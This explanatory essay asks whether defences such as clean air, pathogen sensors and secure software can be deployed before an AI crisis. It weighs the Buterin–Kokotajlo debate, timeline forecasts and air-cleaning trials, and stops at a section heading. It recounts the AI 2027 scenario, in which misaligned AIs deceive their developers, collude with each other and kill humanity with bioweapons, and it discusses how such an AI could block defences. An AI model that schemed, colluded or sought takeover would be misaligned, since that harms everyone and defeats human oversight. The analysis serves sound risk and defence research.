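# Can protective technology be funded and deployed before an AI crisis?

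## What is the case for relying on protective technology against a fast AI takeover?

Protective technology is equipment or software that makes people harder to harm, whoever attacks them. Examples include air filters that remove viruses, sensors that detect unknown pathogens, and computer systems without exploitable flaws. Such technology is relevant to two dangers from artificial intelligence (AI). People might use AI to make weapons that they could not have made alone. Alternatively, AI systems that pursue goals their developers and users did not intend (misaligned AI) might gain control of the world against human wishes (an AI takeover). Most proposals for preventing a takeover concern how to train, test or slow down the AI itself. Some people also want to strengthen the world's defenses, so that an attack would fail or do less damage.

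Protective technology may come too late, because AI may gain dangerous abilities within months, while societies have usually taken years to fund, build and adopt protective equipment. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain Ethereum, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, publicly debated this problem in July 2025 while discussing a scenario that Kokotajlo and four colleagues had published that April.

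### The race ending of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) describes in detail how AI might surpass people at every task. Buterin replied to the darker of its two endings, called "race". In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own AI research. In autumn 2027 its staff find signs that their best model, Agent-4, is working against them, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. Governments come to depend on Agent-5's advice, and by the end of 2028 AI-directed factories are making a million robots a month.

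China's leading AI is misaligned too. In 2029 the two AIs strike a bargain under cover of a peace agreement and give way to a joint successor, Consensus-1, which has no rival. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the rest.

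AI 2027 presents this as one possible future. In November 2025, its authors added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, with median estimates somewhat later.

### Buterin's reply

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) expects AI to take longer to develop than the AI 2027 scenario describes, but he sets that question aside. He objects that the leading AI's economic and destructive powers soar in the scenario while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same. The scenario also has cancer and even ageing cured by 2029, and he argues that a civilisation with such medicine should be much harder to kill with a virus.

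He lists defenses against biological attack that are already in development. Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps would reduce the spread of disease through indoor air. Passive tests would tell people within hours that they have an infection. Other sensors would look for previously unknown viral sequences, which an ordinary PCR test cannot do because it copies a sequence the laboratory already knows. He also wants ways to strengthen the immune system that are safer, more general and easier to make locally than the Covid vaccines.

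Such measures can stop an epidemic by bringing the reproduction number, R, below 1, the level at which an outbreak shrinks. R is the average number of people whom one infected person infects, and R0 is its value before immunity or countermeasures. With R at 3, one case leads to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection, while with R at 0.8, a hundred cases lead to about eleven. The effects of measures that work independently multiply. If R0 is 6, clean air halves transmission and quick testing cuts what remains to a quarter, R falls to 0.75. Buterin guesses that his measures together could divide R0 by ten or twenty. A low R would not save the people whom an attacker infects directly, and an attacker with a dozen pathogens could infect many. But it would keep the infection from spreading to nearly everyone else, and the attack in *AI 2027* requires the infection to spread that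 widely without being noticed.

He admits that his biological defences do not cover mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules) or mosquito-sized killer drones, though he doubts that either could bring such a sudden and clean victory. He also doesn't expect people to fare well in an all-out biological war. He argues only that an AI already in a powerful position might decide against an attack that had a high chance of at least partly failing. *AI 2027* gives this some support, since Consensus-1 delays its betrayal to be surer of winning. But an AI that is able to wait can also use the time to find a way round the defences.

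Buterin says he is more optimistic about hacking than most security specialists. An attacker with sole access to a superhuman bug-finder would do great damage in the short run, but once everyone has such tools, he expects software developers to find the flaws before they release their code. He would add formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program or circuit meets its specification. He would also add sandboxing, which confines a program so that a flaw in it cannot spread. Hardware would need similar care. Some bugs would survive in unimportant software and where people had poorly specified what they wanted, but he does not think they need to survive in the systems that keep people alive.

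Persuasion is the third route, because defences are useless if an AI convinces people they don't need them. To counter this, Buterin wants a less uniform information ecosystem and a personal AI that runs on the user's own device, is loyal to the user and flags manipulation. He concedes that it would be very hard to get everyone using such an AI in a short time, and would accept starting with politicians, civil servants and key company staff.

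The items on the list all reflect his preference for "armor the sheep" over "hunt down all the wolves", which means making targets harder to hurt rather than finding and stopping every attacker. Hunting attackers worldwide requires universal surveillance under a single dominant power, and a capable AI could take over that surveillance system and turn it against the people it was meant to protect. Taking over a filter in a school would give an AI no such power.

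Buterin agrees that many of these countermeasures would be unrealistic to deploy quickly in today's world, but he argues that *AI 2027* describes a different one. In his view, if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters into buildings by then.

Buterin's argument seems right about physical capacity, since a world that makes a million robots a month can fit lamps to ceilings. Its weakness is that it relies on the second-strongest AI to install the defences. In *AI 2027* that is the Chinese system, which is also misaligned and joins the bargain against humanity, so by 2030 there is no second AI to install them. Buterin's reply therefore has to change who holds power in the scenario as well as what technology exists. He accepts much of this. He writes that defence is unrealistic if one actor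 gets far ahead of all others, and he opposes a race to build a single dominant AI for that reason. His defences also depend on the attacking AI not already controlling local security forces, the defenders' computers or public opinion.

### Where defensive acceleration comes from

The reply applied an idea that was then twenty months old. In autumn 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto for technological optimism. Buterin (2023) responded with *My techno-optimism*, which was also optimistic about technology but made an exception for AI. According to a summary in the AI Safety Newsletter, he preferred building defensive technologies to giving governments control of AI so that they could protect everyone. The defences covered cybersecurity, biosecurity, resilient physical infrastructure and a robust information ecosystem. He called the programme d/acc, or defensive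 acceleration, which meant speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers.

Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, argues for accelerating technology that is defensive and decentralised, and explains what goes wrong if any of these three parts is missing. If technology accelerates without favouring defence, attack is easy and catastrophe is a constant risk. If defence is centrally controlled, the central authority is itself a danger. If defence comes without acceleration, technology has to be held back, which he thinks is harmful and, outside a totalitarian world, unstable, because whoever cheats gets ahead.

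In the same essay, Buterin responds to the criticism he found most compelling. AI safety researchers had told him that his programme would be fine if the world had half a century to prepare, but that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three. He proposed legal liability for harm done with AI and, if something stronger proved necessary, the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. He called both measures temporary stopgaps that would give defences more time, and did not claim that defences could be ready in six years. In July he again wrote that slowing superintelligent AI was good. He therefore argues for protective technology together with delay, and it would be unfair to judge his proposal as relying on filters alone.

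### Kokotajlo's answer and the scenario he asked for

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agreed that longer timelines leave more room for defences and that real events would probably be messier than his story. He also agreed that a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could foil any particular method of attack, including bioweapons, if it prepared carefully. But he doubted that such a rival would exist, because he predicted that power would be too concentrated by then, and that even a friendly AI six months behind would probably lose. He also thought the preference for protective technology was too general. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour is not feasible, and for superintelligence he considered it essential that the most powerful AIs at any time be trustworthy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI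 risk, objected in a comment under Kokotajlo's post that people seldom build defences before a disaster, and often don't build them after the first one either.

Kokotajlo then asked Buterin to write his own version of the story, with a page on preparations that people could begin immediately, a page on where events depart from *AI 2027*, and one to three pages on how the misaligned AIs then fail to take over, running to about 2035. He predicted that Buterin would find it difficult to say who builds the tools that resist the AI's persuasion, because in the story nobody can build them until 2028, when OpenBrain and its AI might already be undermining anyone who tries.

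Buterin does not appear to have written such a scenario, but a pseudonymous blogger, Shanzson, attempted one. *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline* follows the race ending until early 2028, when a household robot kills a person and military drones hit the wrong target. Congress then imposes safety tests. A struggling AI company secretly makes a virus that causes a global pandemic, and in 2029 China agrees to pause AI in exchange for American drugs and vaccines. Humanity is saved by accidents and a treaty, with no role for filters or early detection, so the story does not test Buterin's claim.

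The "d/acc Pathway", one of two scenarios reaching to 2035 from the non-profit Foresight Institute, is closer to the subject. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote it and consulted Buterin, among others. The institute offers it as a starting point for criticism, not as a prediction or an answer to Kokotajlo.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), from Kokotajlo's own organisation, the AI Futures Project, explores what might change if the leading AI company had close competitors. In its scenario, OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind. A rival's AI helps to show that Agent-4 is probably misaligned, and the president orders a shutdown. By then Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and it later spreads more copies around the world. The close competitor helps here by exposing the dangerous AI, rather than by fitting out buildings.

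### Deployment lag and the preparation window

A story of the kind Kokotajlo wanted would need a timetable for each defence. That requires estimating the deployment lag, which is the time between when a protective technology first works and when it is used widely enough to protect a population. The lag has five stages, which can overlap.

1. Research. A working lamp or sensor exists, but someone still has to establish how safe it is, how well it performs outside the laboratory and how much of it a building or city needs.
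2. Approval. Regulators license the product, and the bodies that write building codes or purchasing rules make room for it.
3. Manufacture. Factories make enough of it, which may first mean building factories.
4. Installation. Workers fit the equipment, or operators replace the software on machines that may have to keep running meanwhile.
5. Use and upkeep. People switch the equipment on, replace its worn parts and act on its warnings.

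Different defences are delayed at different stages. Secure software needs almost no manufacture, but a hospital or power company still has to install it. Buterin's second-strongest AI would help most with manufacture and installation, and less with approval. Even in *AI 2027*, where new medicines arrive weekly in 2028, they pass through the American drug regulator painfully slowly. The last stage depends on how people behave. In Buterin's January essay, equipment alone does not bring R below 1 in an imaginary pandemic of 2042. The pandemic dies out because air filtering is already widespread and 60% of people wear a mask when an air tester beeps and stay at home when they test positive.

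A lack of funding can delay every stage, because much of this protection is a public good, meaning that it benefits people whether or not they paid and one person's use leaves no less for others. A sensor network that detects a new virus early protects the whole country, including people who paid nothing, so a company that built one would struggle to charge for most of its value.

The lag has to be weighed against the preparation window, the time left to deploy defences before AI could cause or carry out a catastrophic attack. The length of this window depends on the attacker. A terrorist group needs an AI good enough to help with the biology, and it can succeed on its own terms without killing everyone. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI experts, asked for their greatest fear, almost all named a pathogen that spreads too silently and quickly to stop, made by someone with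 AI's help before detection and prevention are ready. The report called this plausible but unlikely. A misaligned AI trying to take over has a much harder task, because it must defeat every serious defence and survive without the people it kills. But it could also interfere with the defences beforehand, by hacking them or talking governments out of them, which few terrorists could do. A filter works the same way against either attacker's virus. Buterin's deterrence argument applies less easily to terrorists, because a group that would be content with partial success has little reason to hold back when that is all it can expect.

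*AI 2027* contains three possible deadlines for deploying protective technology. In its scenario, OpenBrain's model could already give terrorists substantial help with designing bioweapons in late 2025. December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their own future, and the AI releases bioweapons in mid-2030. People could keep installing Buterin's lamps and filters until 2030 only if someone the AI does not control is still free to do so after 2027.

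## How much time might there be to prepare?

*AI 2027* is a story written in early 2025, and its deadlines date from then. Its authors have since changed their forecasts several times, first to later dates and then to earlier ones. Their latest figures again put the decisive developments in 2027.

### The AI 2027 authors' latest forecast

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the things they could measure had advanced at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July, as more data came in. At 65%, the progression from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places within 2027, would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

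In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues made a large change to their forecasts. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. Such a system would be good enough that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, who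 expected the fastest progress of the group, had given the superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

A report on the AI company Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, influenced Lifland and colleagues most. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, which puts events five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, they had estimated the chance of this at less than 4%, even using the most aggressive version of their model. They tried to find out what the model had got wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

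Their dates also vary with the method. If they extend the recent trend in AI's "research taste", roughly its judgement about which experiments to run, the superhuman researcher arrives in July or September 2027. If they extend the trend in how much staff report that AI speeds up their work, it arrives in mid-2028. The full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027. These estimates span well over a year, and much of that spread depends on one report about one company.

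Others think the same evidence points to later dates. The pseudonymous nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024 and still in use in late 2026), notes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. On this reading, each company got a one-time boost from the same new training method, Anthropic later than OpenAI, so there is no reason to expect the acceleration to continue. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model, mainly by assuming that AI will improve only slowly at judging whether a good experimental result is useful in practice, because this skill is hard to measure and therefore hard to train. That change delays the automation of white-collar work by twenty months, from June 2027 to February 2029, but nobody has good data on the assumption.

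In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover could happen within six to twelve months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

### What faster gains in pretraining add

A second piece of evidence arrived in late November. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models since 2022, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February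 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Dividing the preparation window by seven would be a mistake. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which later stages of training made OpenAI's models far more useful. The slow part of the curve therefore understates past progress, which exaggerates the break. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, but doubts it himself.

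gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, has a more mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem it could apply two years of accumulated research at once, on computers that it already had. A catch-up of that kind would run out.

According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR acknowledged in December that two general indexes of AI capability don't show the same jump either. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers. The loss data make a slowdown in 2027 less likely because they show that an important source of improvement is working again, but they don't supply a date.

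### Which forecasters have been wrong

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Anyone who read the leaders' "six months" as six to eighteen months would have predicted progress quite well.

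Like the company leaders, AI 2027 predicted faster progress than occurred. If the same team's November forecast is too fast by as much as the scenario was for 2025, something they expect by the end of 2027 would arrive between spring and summer 2028. This correction is crude, but it suggests a delay of months, which wouldn't be enough for a defence that needs a decade. The record is also only eighteen months long and covers what AI can do, but nobody has a record of predicting when an AI will attempt a takeover.

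### Misuse and takeover have different deadlines

These dates are all for milestones in AI research, but the time to prepare ends with a catastrophic attack. Mowshowitz distinguishes several events that people mean by "timelines", including the first system with a given capability, its first effects on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and a visible takeover. Which of these matters for a defence depends on who is attacking.

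For misuse, the important date is when people who would do harm get a sufficiently capable model, which need not be superhuman at research. They must still find a laboratory and do the work, so that date is the earliest an attack could happen.

That model will usually have existed for a while inside a leading company. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. In a 2025 essay on AI misuse, she argued that trying to permanently stop dangerous capabilities from spreading is the wrong strategy, because many others can soon afford what only the richest companies can do at first. She argued that society should instead treat the first appearance as a warning and use the buffer to protect itself.

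The length of the buffer is therefore crucial. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a rough estimate for 2026 in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He estimated that the leading American companies are mostly within a few months of each other, and that their lead over Chinese models is usually no more than 6–12 months. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them, run them and remove their safeguards. If a frontier model first became good enough to help with a pandemic weapon in early 2027, a freely available equivalent might follow between mid-2027 and early 2028.

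This is an executive's estimate of a general lead, and the lag for biology could differ. Theft would shorten the lag. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman researcher, and perhaps the model itself. An attacker who gets round the safeguards on a commercial model doesn't have to wait for a copy. But Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, thinks Chinese companies are starting to fall behind because Anthropic and OpenAI have made it harder to train new models on their models' output. Even if the lag is the full twelve months, a defence that takes three years to deploy has to be two years into deployment when the warning comes.

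A takeover is much harder, partly because the AI would have to replace human labour, so the attack should come later. But the time for installing defences can run out well before the attack, once an AI has enough influence to stop people from installing them. Mowshowitz considers a point of no return during 2027 realistic but unlikely. The buffer offers no protection here, because a misaligned model could start working towards a takeover inside the company that trained it, before any outsider has used it.

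### How much time slowing AI would add

Companies have begun to slow down a little. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but he wants development to slow. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic did this to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident prompted the decision.

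Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that delaying a training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, and adds that his group's model probably underestimates the effect slightly. The effect is so small because Anthropic's staff and its existing models keep running experiments and finding better methods in the meantime, and the postponed run can use whatever they find. The company mainly loses the additional help that the new model would have given during those weeks. As an illustration, if the new model would have made research 6% faster than the old one does, 42 days without it would mean about two and a half days of lost progress.

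Making a company wait before it uses each new model for research has a larger effect, because the delay recurs with every generation. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier, and Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would postpone the superhuman researcher by about two weeks and the automation of white-collar work by about four weeks. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that superintelligence would come 37 days later with the 14-day wait and 126 days later with the 60-day one. Research continues during each wait with the previous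 model, which is only slightly worse.

OpenAI has suggested that companies agree on common limits to pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, but warned that loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that capability among open-weight models with the same loss still rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier. If that holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov doesn't take for granted, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, which would extend a one-year window to two years.

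None of this comes near the delays Buterin had in mind when he wrote that superintelligence in 10 or 30 years would be much safer than in 3. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day offer extremely small. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei as saying that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but they calculate that his proposals would not gain that much time. Lifland thinks many years are needed and would probably require an agreement with China, since the American lead is much shorter. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research and partly by spreading power across more companies and countries. Spreading power this way would also help supply the rival builders on whom Buterin's defences depend.

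If a company trains a dangerous model but doesn't release it to the public, terrorists have to wait for another developer's model, which gives defenders more time to prepare for misuse. But unlike delaying training, withholding a finished model gives defenders little extra time to prepare for an AI takeover, because the model already exists and may be in use inside the company.

### Three windows to plan with

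Mowshowitz warns against plans that would take too long if the crucial events come in 2027, and equally against plans that would fail if they come later. The three windows below are therefore assumptions for testing defences, not forecasts, and have no probabilities attached. All three start in December 2026.

- Short, about 1 year. AI research becomes largely automatic in 2027, as the AI 2027 authors expect, and a misaligned AI soon has enough influence to block new defences. For misuse, a frontier model becomes dangerous almost immediately and the buffer lasts a year at most.
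- Medium, about 3 years. Progress is fast but meets obstacles of the kind that ronbodkin describes, or AI needs a year or two to turn superhuman research into power over the physical world. Patel's expectation of superintelligence by 2030 also fits here.
- Long, about 10 years. Governments agree on a slowdown like the one proposed for 2040 and enforce it, or AI runs into a barrier that few of these forecasters foresee. Against misuse, an agreement buys ten years only if it also covers open-weight models, because once people have downloaded a dangerous model no government can call it back.

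## How much would cleaner indoor air slow an airborne pandemic?

Cleaner indoor air accounts for the largest share of the reduction in R that Buterin expects. Cleaning the air requires no knowledge of the pathogen and little effort from the people it protects. The time windows in the previous section matter only if the defence works once installed. Laboratory evidence for cleaning the air is strong, but evidence from occupied buildings is much weaker.

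### How air cleaning works

An infected person breathes out particles that carry virus, and the smallest can float for hours. In a closed room, they build up and other people inhale them. Ventilation replaces the room's air with outdoor air. Filtration blows the room's air through a material that traps the particles, usually a high-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filter. Germicidal ultraviolet light damages the virus in the floating particles so that it can no longer infect anyone.

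All of these methods can be measured in equivalent air changes per hour (eACH), the number of times an hour that they replace a room's air or clean it to the same effect. A filter that supplies 250 cubic metres of clean air an hour to a 50-cubic-metre room provides 5 eACH.

A simple model, which assumes that the air in the room is perfectly mixed, relates eACH to the amount of virus that people inhale. Suppose an infected person releases q units of virus an hour into a room of volume V, where one unit is enough to infect 63% of the people who inhale it. Let λ be the total eACH, including the effect of virus that settles or dies by itself. The concentration stops rising when removal matches release, at q ÷ (λ × V). Someone who breathes p cubic metres of air an hour for t hours then inhales:

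dose = (p × q × t) ÷ (λ × V)

Doubling the eACH therefore halves the dose. The first few added air changes provide most of the reduction. In a room that starts with 2 eACH, adding 6 cuts the dose to a quarter of the original, and adding another 92 cuts it to a fiftieth of the original.

When exposure is heavy, cleaner air reduces infections by a smaller proportion than it reduces the dose. In the Wells–Riley model, the chance of infection is 1 − e^(−dose). At a dose of 0.1, a fourfold cut lowers the risk from 9.5% to 2.5%. At a dose of 3, which someone might inhale by spending days in the same room as a patient, the same cut lowers it only from 95% to 53%.

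Ultraviolet lamps at 254 nm can harm skin and eyes, so installers put them in air ducts or shine them across the top of the room, and air currents have to carry the virus to the light. Far-UVC, at about 222 nm, seems safe for people within exposure limits, so it can also treat the surfaces they touch and the air between them. In a joint report on indoor air, the non-profits 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities consider ultraviolet the most promising method because it can reach much higher eACH than the others and makes no noise. They consider filtration practical up to the 8–12 eACH of hospital standards, and high-volume ventilation expensive or impossible in many existing buildings.

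### From one room to a whole population

Buterin multiplied three rough guesses to get an 18-fold cut in transmission. Better air would cut it by a factor of 4, telling infected people immediately that they need to quarantine by a factor of 3, and even a crude boost to the airways' immune defences by a factor of 1.5. He concluded that no existing airborne disease, not even measles, could then spread. The usual estimate of R0 for measles is 12–18, so the three measures together would bring R down to between 0.67 and 1, with no margin at the upper end.

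A fourfold cut is plausible for a single room, but across a population people also infect each other in places where the air is untreated. 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities estimate that ideal use of ventilation, filtration and ultraviolet light in all public buildings in the United States would reduce the transmission of respiratory illness by 30–75%, with a median of 52.5%. That is a reduction by a factor of 1.4 to 4, with a median of 2.1, so Buterin's figure for air is at the top of their range. Their estimate is also rough, because expert reviewers pointed out that no existing model can use transmission in rooms and buildings to predict transmission in a population. The two organisations think that $25,000 would pay for such a model.

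Incomplete coverage alone could explain the difference between the two estimates. Suppose a share c of transmission happens in treated rooms, and treatment cuts it fourfold there. Total transmission then falls by 0.75c. If c is 0.7, the fall is 52.5%, a factor of 2.1 instead of 4. This matches the median, but the match isn't evidence for the explanation, because 0.7 is only an assumption and 52.5% is the midpoint of the published range. With Buterin's other two factors unchanged, the three together would cut transmission by a factor of about 9.5. That would be enough to make a virus with an R0 of 9 or less die out, but measles would still spread, with an R of 1.3 to 1.9.

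| Share of transmission in treated rooms | Factor from air, if treatment cuts transmission there fourfold | All three measures together | Factor from air, if treatment stops all transmission there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.4 | 6.4 | 1.7 |
| 70% | 2.1 | 9.5 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 13.8 | 10 |
| 100% | 4 | 18 | no limit |

Better equipment can't make up for untreated rooms. If 30% of transmission happens elsewhere, even perfect air cleaning gives a factor of only 3.3.

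Homes are the most obvious gap. Families share the same air for many hours a day, often while asleep, and a fourfold cut in dose prevents fewer infections when exposure is that heavy. But the coverage calculation probably understates the benefit of treating public buildings, because it counts every infection equally. An outbreak at home soon runs out of people to infect, and the epidemic continues only if someone carries the virus to another household. If all spread between households happened in treated rooms, a fourfold cut there would reduce the number of households each infected household infects by a factor of four, whatever happened at home. However, people also visit each other's homes, share cars and talk at close range, so the reduction that matters for ending an epidemic is probably between 2.1-fold and fourfold under these assumptions.

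Multiplying the three factors also assumes that each measure works as well alongside the others as it does alone. Isolation and clean air overlap, because someone who stays home after a positive test spends less time in the treated office and more with their family, so the office's filters prevent fewer infections. Uneven adoption is a bigger problem. If some towns install everything and others install nothing, the virus still spreads at close to its original R0 in the unprotected towns, even if the average across all towns looks adequate.

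### Trials of clean air

No trial has tested clean air on a whole population. Trials in care homes, day-care centres and classrooms have mostly found small or uncertain benefits.

*Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025) reports a 110-week trial in four South Australian care homes. The researchers paired similar zones of corridors, lobbies and dining rooms. They ran ultraviolet appliances in one zone of each pair for six weeks, paused for two, then swapped the zones and repeated the cycle. Residents had 227 respiratory infections with the appliances on and 248 with them off. The ratio of the two infection rates was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.09), so the data are compatible with anything from a 23% reduction to a 9% increase. A second analysis, of how fast infections accumulated over the whole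 trial, gave a clearer reduction of 12.2%, but the researchers added it only after extending the trial, so it deserves less weight. The appliances had limited scope to help because bedrooms were untreated and residents moved freely between zones.

*High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes* (Hay, Brierley and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, with 91 English homes and 1,158 residents. Homes chosen at random put portable HEPA filters in shared rooms and in up to 16 bedrooms for one winter. The infection ratio was 0.92 (0.64 to 1.33). A halving of infections is therefore unlikely, but a reduction of a quarter is still possible and would be useful.

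Joseph Allen of Harvard and Linsey Marr of Virginia Tech, both interviewed for CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?*, thought the filters were too weak. Each calculated that the filters cleaned the air only once or twice an hour, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends five air changes an hour. Both also suspected that many filters had been switched off, but this seems to be wrong, since staff recorded the typical bedroom filter as in use on 97% of days.

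Hay and colleagues deliberately kept the airflow low, because residents would not have put up with the noise and draughts of stronger settings. The filters did not always stay on even these quiet settings. In Rees, Brierley and colleagues (2026), *Lessons learned from using high efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filtration units*, a member of staff describes night cleaners accidentally putting the filters into sleep mode when they wiped the touchscreens. The trial is therefore good evidence about portable filters as care homes are likely to use them, but poor evidence about the effect of five or more air changes per hour.

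*Air Purifiers and Acute Respiratory Infections in Residential Aged Care* (Thottiyil Sultanmuhammed Abdul Khadar, Sim and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller Australian trial of stronger filtration. The researchers gave 135 residents a bedroom purifier that provided at least 8 air changes an hour, or 3 on its night setting. For half the trial, each resident had an identical machine without a HEPA filter, and neither the residents nor the researcher who recorded infections knew which was which. About 25% of residents caught an infection with the filter and 34% without it. The odds ratio was 0.57 (0.32 to 1.04), and among the 104 people who completed both halves it was 0.53 (0.28 to 1.00). The researchers concluded that the purifiers do not reduce infections, but their results don't justify that, because the best estimate is a substantial benefit and the trial was too small to settle the matter.

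Young children mix more closely than care-home residents. In *Air cleaning reduces incident infections in day care* (2024), Vartiainen, Ehder-Gahm and colleagues used portable air cleaners in four Helsinki day-care centres to raise the supply of clean air to 2.1–2.9 times its usual level. Infections fell from 0.95 to 0.78 per child per month, a reduction of 18% (2.1% to 31.3%) in their statistical model. They invited 262 children but could analyse only 51, and they relied on parents to report illness. According to the City of Vaasa's *Additional air purifiers were tested in daycare* (2025), a pilot at one centre in that Finnish city produced no significant change in sick leave.

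A Swiss school study, *Air Cleaners and Respiratory Infections in Schools* (2024), recorded 13 absences for respiratory infection with air cleaners and 22 without. The estimated risk ratio was 0.73, but its range of 0.44 to 1.18 includes 1, so the result is compatible with no effect.

The most dramatic result comes from far-UVC, but it is also the least reliable. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ordinary Danish care homes with one that had lamps in its common rooms and another that had them in both common rooms and bedrooms. Hospital-treated infections were 88% lower than in the ordinary homes where only the common rooms had lamps (ratio 0.12, 0.04 to 0.34), but only 31% lower where the bedrooms had them too (0.69, 0.23 to 2.07).

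The 88% reduction weakened when more lamps were added, which should not have happened if the lamps had caused it. The study did not assign the homes at random, and the home with the better result also cleaned its common rooms daily, while the other cleaned them weekly. The infections included urinary ones, many of which come from a patient's own bacteria rather than from the air. UV Medico, which made the lamps, is one of the study's listed affiliations. Kristensen and colleagues call the results preliminary and want a randomised trial.

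Two better-designed trials of ultraviolet could soon improve the evidence, though neither appears to have published results. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* (Nix, Meeker and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised comparison of far-UVC with dummy lamps in Nova Scotia care homes, which the trial register ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists as complete. In the other trial, in France, researchers installed 848 devices in 12 nursing homes, with hidden filters that block the light in half the homes each winter, according to *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices*. The second winter was due to end in April 2026.

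### Why cleaner air has prevented fewer infections than expected

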